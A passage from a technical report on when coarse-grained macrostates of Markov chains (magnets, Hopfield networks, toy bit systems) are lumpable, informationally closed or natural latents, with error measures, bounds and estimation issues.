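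The reduced chain can also be used to study the full one. *Entropy-driven cutoff phenomena* (2011) considers starting distributions that give any two configurations with the same magnetisation the same probability. From these distributions, the full chain approaches equilibrium abruptly if and only if the magnetisation chain does.

Whether the magnetisation also mediates between spins depends on details that don't affect lumpability. Rosas and colleagues analyse a related system, the Hopfield network, which models associative memory. Each of its n neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1), and the strengths of the connections between them store a set of patterns. Each stored pattern has its own magnetisation, which measures how closely the network's current state matches that pattern, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

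All the neurons in this network update at once, using independent random choices. Each neuron's input includes its own state, which makes the input a fixed combination of the magnetisations. Two microstates with the same magnetisations therefore give the same probability distribution over the next microstate, so the magnetisations mediate exactly between one microstate and the next, unlike the count in the urn model.

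If the network stores a single pattern in which every neuron is on, it is a mean-field magnet with synchronous updates. Given the magnetisation m_t at time t, each spin independently points up at time t + 1 with probability (1 + tanh βm_t)/2. The magnetisation is therefore like the bias of a coin flipped once for each spin, and it mediates exactly between any groups of spins at time t + 1.

The magnetisation at time t + 1 is not a natural latent, because it is the exact fraction of "heads" among these flips and fails for the same reason as the exact frequencies of a die. If β = 0, the spins are independent and the errors between two halves match those of the gas, which are 5.0 bits for mediation and 5.5 bits for redundancy with 1,000 spins.

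*A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (2023) describes a similar hidden variable for the magnet at equilibrium, without reference to any earlier time. This single random variable determines the probability distribution of every spin, as a coin's unknown bias does for every flip. Neither the variable nor the bias is a function of the resulting spins or flips.

The result depends on synchronous updates. If only one spin changes at each step, the configuration barely changes, so the earlier magnetisation nearly determines the present count. With 1,000 spins at β = 0, the magnetisation is still lumpable, but its earlier value leaves a mediation error of about 3.5 bits between the two halves one step later.

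*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* sets the self-connections to zero in its Hopfield example. This adds a small term to the exact input to each neuron, proportional to the neuron's own state and to the number of patterns divided by n, which the paper's formula omits. With one stored pattern, the magnetisation remains lumpable by symmetry but mediates only approximately, because each neuron's next state depends slightly on its present one. With three or more patterns, lumpability can also become approximate, because two microstates with identical magnetisations can have slightly different chances of reaching a given next magnetisation.

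### The direction of an ordered magnet

The magnetisation is lumpable at every temperature, but the information that groups of spins share changes completely at the critical point. The next table compares four possible latents between two halves of a synchronous magnet with 1,001 spins. Each cell gives the mediation error followed by the redundancy error, in bits.

| Latent | Disordered, β = 0.5 | Ordered, β = 1.5 |
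|---|---|---|
| Magnetisation one step earlier | 0 and 6.1 | 0 and 5.1 |
| Present magnetisation | 5.0 and 5.6 | 4.1 and 4.6 |
| Sign of the present magnetisation | 0.35 and 0.67 | 0.005 and below 0.001 |
| A constant | 0.015 and 0 | 1.005 and 0 |

In the disordered magnet, the halves are almost independent, so a constant is an approximate natural latent. In the ordered magnet, each half reveals whether most spins point up or down, and the halves share almost no other information, so the sign of the magnetisation is an excellent natural latent. The exact magnetisation is a poor natural latent in both phases, whether the observer uses its present value or the earlier value that mediates perfectly.

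A small sample of spins is enough to identify the direction of the ordered magnet. At β = 1.5, the typical magnetisation is 0.86 or −0.86, so about 93% of the spins agree with the majority. Observing ten spins leaves only 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about the magnet's direction. At β = 0.5, it leaves 0.994 bits, so estimating the direction from the majority of the ten is hardly better than guessing.

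Rounding the magnetisation to its sign again violates the Kemeny–Snell condition for exact lumpability, in both the disordered and the ordered magnet. A magnet with almost as many up spins as down spins may well reverse at the next step, while one with a magnetisation of 0.86 almost certainly won't. This difference produces a closure error of 0.04 bits in the disordered magnet. In the ordered magnet, the error is less than 10⁻⁹⁰ bits, too small for an observer to notice, because the system almost never visits the configurations from which a reversal is likely.

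A macrostate can be exactly lumpable and still omit the sign of the magnetisation. Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of a magnet is informationally closed when exchanging spins does not change it. In a Curie–Weiss magnet without an external field, the energy determines only the absolute value of the magnetisation. Levin and colleagues note that the magnetisation chain started from −s behaves like a mirror image of the chain started from s, and this symmetry makes the energy Markov.

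The energy therefore merges k up spins with n − k up spins, just as the lumpable macrostate of the gas merged opposite counts. In the ordered phase, this discards the one bit that different parts of the magnet share. Between two groups of ten spins at β = 1.5, the energy has a mediation error of 0.999 bits. Reducing the magnetisation to its absolute value preserves exact lumpability, while reducing it to its sign produces the natural latent.

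The sign of the magnetisation in an ordered magnet is also a good natural latent across time. For updates of one spin at a time, Levin and colleagues prove that when β > 1, the chain takes a time at least exponential in n to approach equilibrium. If a modified rule keeps the magnetisation from becoming negative, the chain needs only on the order of n log n steps. Almost all the delay therefore comes from waiting for the magnetisation to change sign. At lags between these two timescales, the earlier and later configurations should have little in common except the sign. When β < 1, there is no slow variable of this kind, and the whole chain settles in about n log n / (2(1 − β)) steps.

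A Hopfield network can settle into more than two states. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* describes networks of 400 neurons that store the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection, 24 patterns in all. The symmetries of a square give coarser macrostates, such as the evidence for each letter regardless of its orientation. These macrostates predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of values did.

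That experiment tests whether the macrostate can be predicted, not whether the neurons are redundant. If noise is low and the network has settled on one pattern, a sample of neurons can identify that pattern only if the stored patterns differ at those positions. Ten neurons would distinguish two unrelated random patterns 99.9% of the time, but they might not distinguish a G from a J, because all ten could lie where the two images match.

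### Magnets on a grid

One of Wentworth and Lorell's intuitive examples is a different magnet, the Ising model on a large square grid, where each spin tends to align with its immediate neighbours and does not directly influence distant ones. Their parts are large chunks of the grid that are far apart. When neighbouring spins are only weakly correlated, these chunks are approximately independent, and the natural latent is empty. When the correlations are strong enough, most spins settle into the same direction. The chunks are then approximately independent given this direction, and any sufficiently large chunk reveals it.

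Wentworth and Lorell treat this change in which variable is the natural latent, rather than a change in its value, as the defining feature of a phase change. The natural latent also changes in the mean-field magnet, from a constant in one phase to the sign of the magnetization in the other.

The choice of parts needs more care on the grid because distance matters. Adjacent spins influence each other in ways that the overall direction doesn't explain, so the direction is not a natural latent between single spins. In the mean-field magnet, all spins are equally close to each other. The direction still isn't a natural latent between single spins there, but only because one spin gives too little evidence about it, leaving 0.37 bits of uncertainty at β = 1.5.

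The magnetisation is no longer lumpable on the grid. Exchanging two distant spins gives each of them new neighbours, which changes how they are likely to behave, so the exchange is not a symmetry of the rules. The grid's symmetries, such as shifts and rotations, preserve the spins' relative arrangement, and their orbits are far smaller than the set of all configurations with a given magnetisation.

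Two configurations with equal numbers of up and down spins show the difference. In the first, the up spins fill the left half of a large grid. In the second, up and down spins alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Suppose the grid updates one randomly chosen spin at a time by the same kind of rule as before, and the coupling between neighbours is slightly stronger than the grid needs to become ordered (βJ = 0.5, where J is the strength of each interaction). In the first configuration, nearly every spin agrees with its four neighbours and has a 2% probability of flipping when chosen. In the second, every spin disagrees with all four neighbours and has a 98% probability of flipping. Both configurations have zero magnetisation, but the next update will almost certainly leave it unchanged in the first and change it in the second.

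## Natural latents that are not lumpable

In the ordered magnet, the sign of the magnetisation is a good natural latent that only narrowly fails the Kemeny–Snell condition. The example below shows that a natural latent between components can be exact and still fail that condition as badly as a two-valued macrostate can. From here on, numbers without a named source were calculated for this report.

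### A copied bit and a hidden switch

Take a system of several components, each holding a copy of the same bit, S. The first component also holds a second bit, W, which never changes. At each step, every copy of S flips if W is 1 and otherwise stays the same (S becomes S XOR W). The two bits start as independent fair coin tosses. Because the copies always agree, the system has only four microstates, one for each combination of S and W, and they remain equally likely.

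S is an exact natural latent between the components at every moment. Each component alone determines S, so the redundancy error is zero. Once S is known, only the first component can still be uncertain, so the components are independent given S and the mediation error is also zero. Neither step depends on the probabilities of S and W, so the result holds for any starting distribution.

S is not lumpable. The block S = 0 contains one microstate with W = 0, which always leads to S = 0 next, and one with W = 1, which always leads to S = 1. The microstate determines the next value of S, but to an observer who knows only the present S, 0 and 1 are equally likely. The closure error is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If S and W are instead strings of 100 bits, and each bit of W controls one bit of S, the closure error is 100 bits and S is still an exact natural latent.

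Another example is a gas in a container with a heater on a timer in one corner. Whenever the gas has settled, any chunk of it reveals the temperature. But the temperature an hour later depends on the timer, and chunks away from that corner give no information about the timer's setting.

S is also typically not lumpable. The transition matrices that make S lumpable form a null set, both among those that keep the four microstates equally likely and among transition matrices in general.

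The example works only because the parts are components. As shown earlier, exact mediation between successive microstates implies lumpability, so S, which is not lumpable, can't be a natural latent across time. Its mediation error across time is 1 bit, all of it closure error. W is lumpable because it never changes.

### What the past of S reveals

Two successive values of S reveal W, since they are equal if W is 0 and different if W is 1. An observer who has seen a 0 followed by a 1 knows that the next value is 0, but one who saw only the 1 can't tell. Because the earlier value improves the forecast, S is not a Markov chain when W starts as a fair coin toss. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) describes this effect more generally, saying that past states can improve predictions at a coarse level even when they add nothing for an observer of the detailed level.

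Suppose that the first component replaces W with a new random bit after each step. This is a relabeled version of Rosas and colleagues' chain, which is weakly but not strongly lumpable. The past of S reveals only values of W that the system has already used, so S is Markov. The closure error is still 1 bit because the first component holds the next value of W.

Rosas and colleagues separate these cases by comparing the uncertainty about the next macrostate given the present macrostate, given the present and past macrostates, and given the microstate. Each of these three uncertainties is no larger than the one before. For a stationary chain that can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period, strong lumpability means all three are equal, while weak lumpability requires only that the first two are. The table gives the three uncertainties, in bits, for the copied bit.

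| Behaviour of W | Given the present S | Given present and past S | Given the microstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips after 1% of steps | 1 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Redrawn after every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawn only at the moment of use | 1 | 1 | 1 |

S is an exact natural latent between the components in every row, but it is lumpable only in the last, where no component stores W in advance. (The chain with a fixed W can't reach every state from every other, but a closure error above zero rules out lumpability in any chain.)

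Lumpability fails for different reasons in the first and third rows. When W is fixed, S is informationally closed if the observer can use S's past, but it isn't Markov. When the first component redraws W, S is Markov but not informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues prove that a macrostate with both properties is strongly lumpable.

### The cost of restoring lumpability

Adding W to the macrostate removes the closure error of 1 bit but introduces a redundancy error of 1 bit. The pair (S, W) identifies the microstate, so it is lumpable, and it still mediates between the components. But only the first component contains W, so every other component leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair.

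Adding something other than W to S would also violate the redundancy condition. If each component determined some macrostate finer than S, then S would determine it too, by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on mediators, so it would not be finer than S. The same argument applies to any exact natural latent that isn't lumpable, so every lumpable refinement of such a latent fails the redundancy condition.

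Macrostates that don't refine S do no better. Seven of the 15 ways to group the four microstates are lumpable. The next table compares these seven with S when W is fixed and the system has two components.

| Macrostate | Lumpable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | No | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| S and W | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| W | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Whether S is permanently 0 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.5 |
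| Whether S is permanently 1 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Whether S is permanently 0, permanently 1 or alternating | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| W, and also S if W is 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |

Every lumpable macrostate has a total error of at least 1 bit, so an observer who requires lumpability has to give up a good deal of redundancy or mediation.

The conflict can disappear if each part is a component's record of two successive moments instead of one. Two successive values of S determine W, so every record determines the pair (S, W), and the pair determines everything in the records. The pair is therefore an exact natural latent between the records, and it is also lumpable. This works because W is fixed and affects S before the observer needs to know it. If the first component redraws W after each step, the other components' records contain no information about the value the system will use next.

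### Making a macrostate predict itself

Using past values is a general way to improve a macrostate, and the theory of causal states describes how much they can improve it. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A sequence of coin tosses has one causal state, because no history improves the forecast, and a sequence that repeats every p steps has p causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that causal states give the smallest representation of a process that predicts it accurately.

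Causal states form a Markov chain even when the observations don't. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) applies this to a physical system whose observer sees only a coarse variable. Each observation narrows down the microstate, so grouping the histories into causal states also groups the microstates into a new, Markovian macrostate.

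When W is fixed, the history of S has four causal states: permanently 0, permanently 1, alternating and now at 0, and alternating and now at 1. These correspond to the four values of (S, W), so the method gives the same repair as before. If every component also held private digits that never affected S, the causal states would exclude those digits but still include W. The method adds any information needed to forecast S, wherever in the system it is stored. The self-prediction criterion makes no reference to parts, so it doesn't guarantee that the enlarged macrostate can be recovered from each part.

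The method can also discard the macrostate altogether. If the first component redraws W after each step, the history of S never improves the forecast, so S has only one causal state. This state is a constant, so it is lumpable and redundant, but it leaves a mediation error of 1 bit between two components.

Rosas and colleagues detect cases like this with a second set of causal states, which group histories of the microstate by what they predict about the macrostate. They prove that a macrostate is informationally closed exactly when this set matches the causal states of the macrostate's own history. The two sets match when W is fixed. When W is redrawn, the second set has two states, one for each value of S XOR W, which is the next value of S, while the history of S has only one causal state.

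In a Markov chain, two microstates belong to the same causal state of the microscopic process when their rows in the transition matrix are identical. Identical rows are also the condition for one-step mediation, so these causal states form the coarsest grouping of microstates that mediates exactly between successive microstates.

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to connect informational closure to lumpability. Under the same conditions as before, each informationally closed macrostate corresponds to a strongly lumpable grouping of the microscopic causal states, and each such grouping gives an informationally closed macrostate. A weakly lumpable grouping guarantees only that the macrostate's causal states are a coarser version of the microscopic ones.

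In the first of these results, the lumpable grouping consists of the macrostate's own causal states, which may be finer than the macrostate. For example, in the copied bit with a fixed W, S is informationally closed, but the lumpable grouping is (S, W).

Without informational closure, a macrostate's history can have more causal states than the system has microstates. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with states a, b and c in which an observer sees only whether the state is a. States a and b have the same transition probabilities, while c never leads to b and has a different probability of leading to a than they do. For example, suppose a and b each lead to all three states with probability 1/3, while c leads to a with probability 2/3 and stays at c with probability 1/3.

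After n consecutive observations of "not a", the chain is in c with probability n/(n + 1). The chance of a return to a is therefore 1/2 after one such observation, 5/9 after two and 7/12 after three, rising towards 2/3 as the run grows. Each run length gives a different forecast, so the history has infinitely many causal states, and no grouping of the three microstates can reproduce them. An observer who could see the microstate would need to know only whether the chain is in c.

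### Causal states between parts

A process's past determines its causal state, which mediates between the past and the future because it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. To be a natural latent between the two, the causal state must also be recoverable from the future, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the causal state of a bit that occasionally flips at random, like the slow bit in the two-bit chain, is its present value, which can be recovered from the future only approximately.

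If an exact natural latent between past and future exists, it must be the causal state. The past determines such a latent, and the latent contains all the predictive information in the past. The causal state is the smallest variable with these two properties, so the latent determines it. The causal state also mediates between past and future, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem it determines the latent. The copied bit with a fixed W is an example, since the next two values of S determine both W and the present S.

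Researchers in agent foundations have described natural latents as a generalisation of causal states, in which the parts can be any set of variables instead of a past and a future. Their informal definition used a form of weak redundancy that lets a latent contain noise unrelated to the system. For example, a latent could consist of S and a coin toss that no component records.

Requiring the latent to be a function of the parts excludes noise. Equivalently, the latent must have no entropy beyond the information it shares with the parts. Macrostates satisfy this condition because they are functions of the microstate. A first attempt instead required the latent to have the same entropy as all the parts together, but this wrongly rules out S in the copied-bit example, where S has 1 bit of entropy and the whole system has 2. Another way to exclude noise is to replace the latent with the probabilities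 it implies for the parts.

The generalised construction calculates, for each possible arrangement of the parts, the probabilities for each part given the others. It then merges the arrangements that give the same probabilities for every part. In the copied bit, this merges microstates that differ only in W, because W doesn't help to predict any other component at the same moment, and the result is S. The same principle keeps W when applied to the past and future of S, because W helps to predict the next value. Both results are natural latents, but only the one across time is lumpable.

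The proposal came with a caveat that the construction doesn't always produce a natural latent. In a typical joint distribution, no two arrangements give the same conditional probabilities, so the construction merges none of them and returns the whole microstate. For example, suppose two bits take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/3 if the second is 0, and with probability 1/4 if the second is 1. The second bit's probabilities also depend on the first, so all four arrangements stay separate. The resulting latent mediates exactly, but its redundancy error is 0.965 bits. A constant would have been an excellent approximate natural latent, because the two bits share only 0.006 bits of information.

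## What approximate lumpability does and does not bound

Transition probabilities estimated from a real system almost never satisfy the Kemeny–Snell condition exactly, so anyone who applies the theory needs to know what approximate lumpability guarantees. That depends partly on how one measures the deviation from the condition, and the measures in use can give completely different results for the same macrostate.

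### Measures of approximate lumpability

The closure error compares forecasts from the macrostate with forecasts from the microstate. For the failed grouping in the Land of Oz, snow versus no snow, it is 0.026 bits.

*A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation* (Amjad, Blöchl and Geiger, 2017) instead compares the true sequence of macrostates with a Markov chain fitted to it using the probabilities P(Z_{t+1} | Z_t). The Kullback–Leibler divergence rate measures, in bits per step, how far the true sequence diverges from the fitted chain in the long run. It equals H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t) minus the entropy of the next macrostate given all earlier ones.

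The microstate predicts at least as well as the macrostate's past does, so the divergence rate can't exceed the closure error. In Oz the rate is only 0.0018 bits per day, because past records of snow barely help predict whether a snowless day is sunny or rainy. For Rosas and colleagues' weakly lumpable chain, whose blocks behave like coin tosses, the rate is zero and the closure error is 1 bit. The rate often matters more to someone who will never see the microstate, but Amjad and colleagues point out that it has no explicit formula even in simple cases. The closure error is an upper limit that one can calculate directly.

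Both quantities are averages, here over the stationary distribution, and an average can hide rare microstates that behave very differently. Amjad and colleagues convert a closure error of δ into a worst-case limit. For every microstate and every set of blocks, the true probability of moving into the set differs from the fitted chain's by at most

ε = √(ln 2 · δ / (2μ)),

where μ is the stationary probability of the rarest microstate. In Oz this gives 0.21. The largest actual gap is 0.17, on sunny days, when the chance of snow is 1/2 and the fitted chain puts it at 1/3.

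In a large system, μ is so small that the limit may be useless. For example, in the ordered magnet of 1,001 spins, the sign of the magnetisation has a closure error below 10⁻⁹⁰ bits. But from a configuration with 501 spins up and 500 down, the sign reverses at the next step with probability 0.48, while the fitted chain assigns almost no probability to a reversal.

A third measure is the sum of the absolute errors in the microstate probabilities. In *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, Michel and Siegle bound this sum for a reduced model that tracks the probability of each block and divides it among the block's members according to fixed weights. After k steps, the sum is at most an initial error plus k times a per-step error. The initial error depends on the starting distribution, while the per-step error depends only on the transition matrix, the reduced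 matrix and the weights.

For snow against no snow, with weights of 1/3 for sun and 2/3 for rain, the per-step error is 1/6. The sum of absolute errors cannot exceed 2, so this bound is uninformative from the twelfth day on.

| Measure | What it compares | Starting distribution | Snow against no snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence rate | The sequence of macrostates and a fitted Markov chain | Stationary | 0.0018 bits per step |
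| Closure error | Forecasts from the macrostate and from the microstate | Any, here stationary | 0.026 bits |
| Per-step distribution error | True and reconstructed probabilities of microstates | Any, with a separate initial error | 0.167 |

The last two measures can rank two groupings of the same chain in opposite orders. In Rosas and colleagues' chain, grouping the states into {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives a closure error of 1 bit. If the weights are equal, the per-step distribution error of this grouping is zero, because each jump leaves the two members of a block equally likely. The odd/even grouping has a closure error of zero and a per-step distribution error of 1, because an odd state leads only to states 1 and 2, whereas the reduced model spreads the probability over all four.

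The starting distribution can also affect the error bound without affecting the accuracy of the macrostate forecasts. With equal weights for rain and snow, the Nice/Bad grouping in Oz has a per-step distribution error of zero. If it is certainly raining today, the initial error is 1 and the bound stays at 1 forever, even though the forecasts of Nice and Bad are exact from the first day.

### How the error accumulates

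Suppose a forecaster knows only Z_0 and uses the fitted chain to predict the whole path Z_1, …, Z_T. The average divergence of the true path probabilities, given the full microstate X_0, from this prediction is

D_T = T · H(Z_1 | Z_0) − H(Z_1, …, Z_T | X_0).

The chain rule splits the last entropy into one term for each step, the uncertainty about Z_{t+1} given X_0 and the path so far. Learning X_t as well can only lower this term, and once the observer knows X_t the earlier states add nothing. Each term is therefore at least H(Z_{t+1} | X_t). Each step contributes at most H(Z_1 | Z_0) − H(Z_1 | X_0), which is the closure error, so

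D_T ≤ Tδ.

For a week of snow forecasts in Oz, the limit is 0.185 bits and the actual divergence is about 0.039 bits. Most of that divergence comes from the first day, because today's weather soon has little effect on the forecast. For the copied bit with a fixed switch W, the divergence equals the limit. The fitted chain models each new value of S as a coin toss, while the microstate determines the entire path, so the divergence grows by 1 bit at every step.

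By Pinsker's inequality, the fitted chain's probability for any event along the path is off by at most √(ln 2 · Tδ / 2), on average over starting microstates. With a closure error of one millionth of a bit, the average error over 10,000 steps is at most 6 percentage points.

The final macrostate is part of the path, so the same argument bounds the closure error at lag T, I(X_0; Z_T | Z_0), by Tδ. The closure error is the first of the two terms that make up the mediation error across time. The second term, the within-block memory, does not appear in the derivation.

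### Why closure error does not limit the other errors

No function of δ bounds the mediation error of every macrostate. The lumpable bit beside 1,000 slow ones has δ = 0 but a mediation error of 919 bits, and adding more slow bits raises this error without limit. No function of δ bounds the redundancy error either. A label with K equally likely values that the system redraws at every step, without keeping a record of the old value, is lumpable but has a redundancy error of log₂ K bits, which is its whole entropy.

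Across time, an inequality does run in the other direction. The closure error can't exceed the mediation error at a lag of one step. Another cost function fits into the same ordering. Amjad and colleagues discuss a predictability cost,

I(X_0; X_1) − I(Z_0; Z_1),

which is the dependence between successive microstates that successive macrostates fail to reproduce, and note that it is at least as large as the closure error. The mediation error lies between the two. It equals I(X_0; X_1) − I(Z_0; X_1), and Z_0 can't share more information with Z_1 than with X_1. For a stationary chain at a lag of one step, then,

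divergence rate ≤ closure error ≤ mediation error ≤ predictability cost.

For snow against no snow, the four values are 0.0018, 0.026, 0.075 and 0.102 bits. A small predictability cost therefore guarantees good mediation, but a small closure error does not. None of the four bounds the redundancy error, because giving each microstate its own block makes all four zero while maximizing the redundancy error.

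### Persistence and mixing as bounds

Two further assumptions do give a natural latent across time. The first is that the macrostate rarely changes over the lag. Let q be the probability that Z_T differs from Z_0, and let K be the number of blocks. Someone who sees the later microstate and guesses that the macrostate has not changed is wrong with probability q. Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on the redundancy error:

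H(Z_0 | X_T) ≤ h(q) + q log₂(K − 1).

The first term covers the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers the uncertainty about which other block is right if it is. With 1,000 blocks and a 1% chance of a change, the limit is 0.18 bits, while the entropy can be as high as 10 bits. If the chance of changing block is at most r at each step, q is at most Tr.

The second assumption is that the system forgets where in its block it started. Suppose that, from any two microstates in the same block, the probabilities of any event at time T differ by at most η. If there are N microstates and η is small,

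I(X_0; X_T | Z_0) ≤ h(η) + η log₂(N − 1).

This is because the distribution of X_T from one microstate also differs by at most η from the average over its block, so one can draw a state from each distribution so that the two draws agree with probability at least 1 − η. Fano's inequality then limits the difference between the two distributions' entropies, and the mediation error is the average of these differences.

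In the network of two 50-node communities with the strongest internal links, q is 0.0051 and η is 0.0008 at lag 10. The redundancy bound is 0.046 bits, which equals the true value here. The mediation bound is 0.015 bits, while the true value is below 0.001 bits. A longer lag raises the redundancy bound and lowers the mediation bound, which produces the window of lags.

The mediation bound is weak for large systems unless η is very small, because it grows with log₂(N − 1), which is roughly the number of bits in the microstate. With 1,000 bits, η = 0.001 guarantees only that the mediation error is at most about 1.01 bits, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 bits requires η to be about 0.0001.

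Neither bound assumes lumpability. When both assumptions hold, approximate lumpability at lag T follows from them, since the closure error at that lag is part of the mediation error. Knowing that δ is small in advance helps with only one of the two terms in

mediation error ≤ Tδ + I(X_0; X_T | Z_0, Z_T),

and the within-block memory still needs a limit of its own.

Persistence and mixing do not directly bound the errors in the natural latent conditions across components at one moment, because the transition matrix matters only through the distribution it produces. Fano's inequality still applies if q is the probability that the best guess of the macrostate from one component is wrong. How small q is depends on how the system stores the macrostate. Establishing mediation requires a separate argument about what else the components share.

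### A test for a proposed macrostate

These results suggest a procedure for checking a macrostate that someone has proposed:

1. Fix the parts, and fix the lag as well if the parts are the system at two times. Changing them after seeing the results makes it easy to find a division that flatters the macrostate.
2. Estimate the closure, mediation and redundancy errors separately. A high redundancy error suggests a coarser macrostate, while a high mediation error suggests a finer one. A high closure error points to a missing variable or to useful information in the macrostate's history.
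3. Compare each error with the macrostate's entropy. The closure and redundancy errors can't exceed it, so a ratio near 1 is complete failure. The mediation error has no such ceiling, so it also needs comparing with the total dependence between the parts.
4. Repeat the calculation with larger and smaller parts.

The last step turns out differently for the sign of an ordered magnet and the particle count of a gas. Ten spins are enough to reveal the sign, and the sign still mediates well between entire halves of the magnet. For the particle count, using smaller parts reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error, so no part size makes both errors small.

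A macrostate should also have a smaller total error than each of three trivial latents that exist for any two parts X and Y. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) works out their total errors: I(X; Y) for a constant, H(X | Y) for a copy of X, and H(Y | X) for a copy of Y.

However, the three trivial errors can all be large even when a perfect latent exists. A commenter on the essay gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits that agree in their first k bits and are otherwise independent. Each trivial latent has an error of k bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent.

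### Searching for macrostates

Geiger describes the search for approximately lumpable groupings as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the Markov chain that best fits a given grouping, and the outer problem is to find the grouping that allows the best fit. The cost function determines what kind of macrostate the search finds.

Amjad and colleagues warn against using the closure error alone. A constant macrostate always minimises it, and even a search with a fixed number of blocks may settle on a grouping whose successive values are almost independent. In a reversible chain, such a macrostate has nearly the largest redundancy error possible for its entropy, so a search that minimises only the closure error can lead away from natural latents.

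In the two-bit chain, when Z flips with probability 0.01 and W with probability 0.5, the closure error is zero for Z, for W and for the macrostate that records whether they match, so it cannot be used to choose between them. The predictability cost is zero for Z and 0.919 bits for the other two, so minimising it selects Z, the slow bit, which is the approximate natural latent. Amjad and colleagues propose a cost function that trades closeness to a Markov chain against preserving dependence over time, with an adjustable parameter that sets the balance. They also give a simple heuristic for minimising it. Michel and Siegle offer two algorithms that search for reduced models with low bounds on the distribution error.

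A search for natural latents can use a similar quantity. For any macrostate Z of the parts X_1, …, X_n,

mediation error = total dependence between the parts + H(Z) − Σ I(X_i; Z),

and the redundancy errors of the parts add up to nH(Z) − Σ I(X_i; Z). Among macrostates of equal entropy, raising Σ I(X_i; Z) therefore lowers the mediation error and the summed redundancy errors together. Across time, this means maximising I(Z_0; X_T), whereas the predictability cost at lag T rewards I(Z_0; Z_T). For a lumpable macrostate of a stationary reversible chain, the two are the same.

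*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggests another way to find candidates in a dataset, which is to look for three variables that each mediate between the other two. Any one of them is then a natural latent over the other two, under a definition that allows the latent its own noise.

### Estimating the errors from finite data

The obvious estimates, which replace probabilities with observed frequencies, are too high for the closure and mediation errors because chance differences between rows look like real information. The estimated redundancy error is too low. If every microstate appears only once in the data, each one seems to identify its macrostate perfectly, whatever the macrostate is.

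With M microstates, K blocks and n observed transitions, a truly lumpable macrostate has an estimated closure error of about

(M − K)(K − 1) / (2n ln 2)

bits, provided that every microstate can lead to every block and appears many times. For the parity of 20 bits, reducing this bias to 0.01 bits takes about 76 million transitions. Doing the same for the mediation error between successive microstates would take about 79 trillion if every transition were possible, because the observer has to estimate the probability of each next microstate instead of each next block. So the property that is easiest to check from data is the one that reveals least about naturalness.

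These errors are easier to estimate when the rules permit only a few transitions. Predictive models trained on some of the data and tested on the rest also help. When a model predicts Z from a single part, its average test loss in bits is an upper bound on that part's redundancy error, apart from sampling error. For the closure and mediation errors, this method tends to give lower bounds, because a model can miss useful detail in the microstate. A low estimate of either error is therefore weak evidence unless the model is good at finding such detail.

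### The resampling result

A macrostate is a function of the microstate, but many latents, such as the bias of Wentworth and Lorell's die, are not. For these "stochastic" latents, the redundancy errors are I(Λ; X | Y) and I(Λ; Y | X), the information each part adds about the latent once the other part is known. If a stochastic latent satisfies the conditions exactly, so does some deterministic latent, meaning one that is a function of the parts. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds when the conditions are satisfied only approximately.

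*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* sets out the first step of a proof announced in August 2025. The step replaces the latent with a random draw from its distribution given one part alone. Redundancy suggests this should change little, since either part gives nearly all the available information about the latent. The essay concluded that if both original redundancy errors are at most ε, the new one is at most 9ε.

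Gillen and Harwood found the flaw that October. The proof shrank all the errors by revealing the latent only with a small probability, then used an approximation that is valid for small errors. But the errors must be small relative to the probabilities, which shrink too, so the approximation may not become accurate. A discussion below the essay includes counterexamples with a ratio above ten, and then a family in which the ratio is unbounded. A weaker result still holds. Forcing the joint distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other produces no more error than the sum of the errors from forcing each separately.

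The resampling claim is therefore false when Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the errors. Later in October, Lorell showed that it holds for both mediation and redundancy under Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each error of the resampled latent is at most five times the sum of the three original errors.

The larger conjecture survived the failure of its original proof. Harwood and Gillen searched for counterexamples among pairs of two-valued and three-valued variables, and never found a best deterministic latent with more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026 Lorell, working with language models, proved the conjecture for any two finite variables, and the computer program Lean has checked the proof. The first version of the proof guaranteed a ratio of at most 1,771. Others have since reduced the bound to 96, shown that no constant below 1.948 can work,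 and extended the result to any number of parts, with a constant that depends on that number.

A constant of 96 is still too large for many examples. For two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees that some function of the flips has a total error of at most about 96 bits. The batches share only 3.9 bits of information, so even a constant function has a total error far below that bound. Rounding the first batch's fraction of heads to ten ranges gives a total error of 1.4 bits.

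The guarantee also applies only to the total error. For example, suppose one variable is a fair bit and the other is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. A latent that reveals the fair bit with probability 1% and is otherwise blank has redundancy errors totaling 0.0008 bits, and its mediation error is 1% lower than a constant's. Any function of the two bits with a lower mediation error than a constant has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.081 bits, a hundred times as much. A noisy latent can carry a small fraction of the information in a variable, which a macrostate cannot do because it must either distinguish two microstates or merge them.

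## What each property guarantees to someone who uses the macrostate

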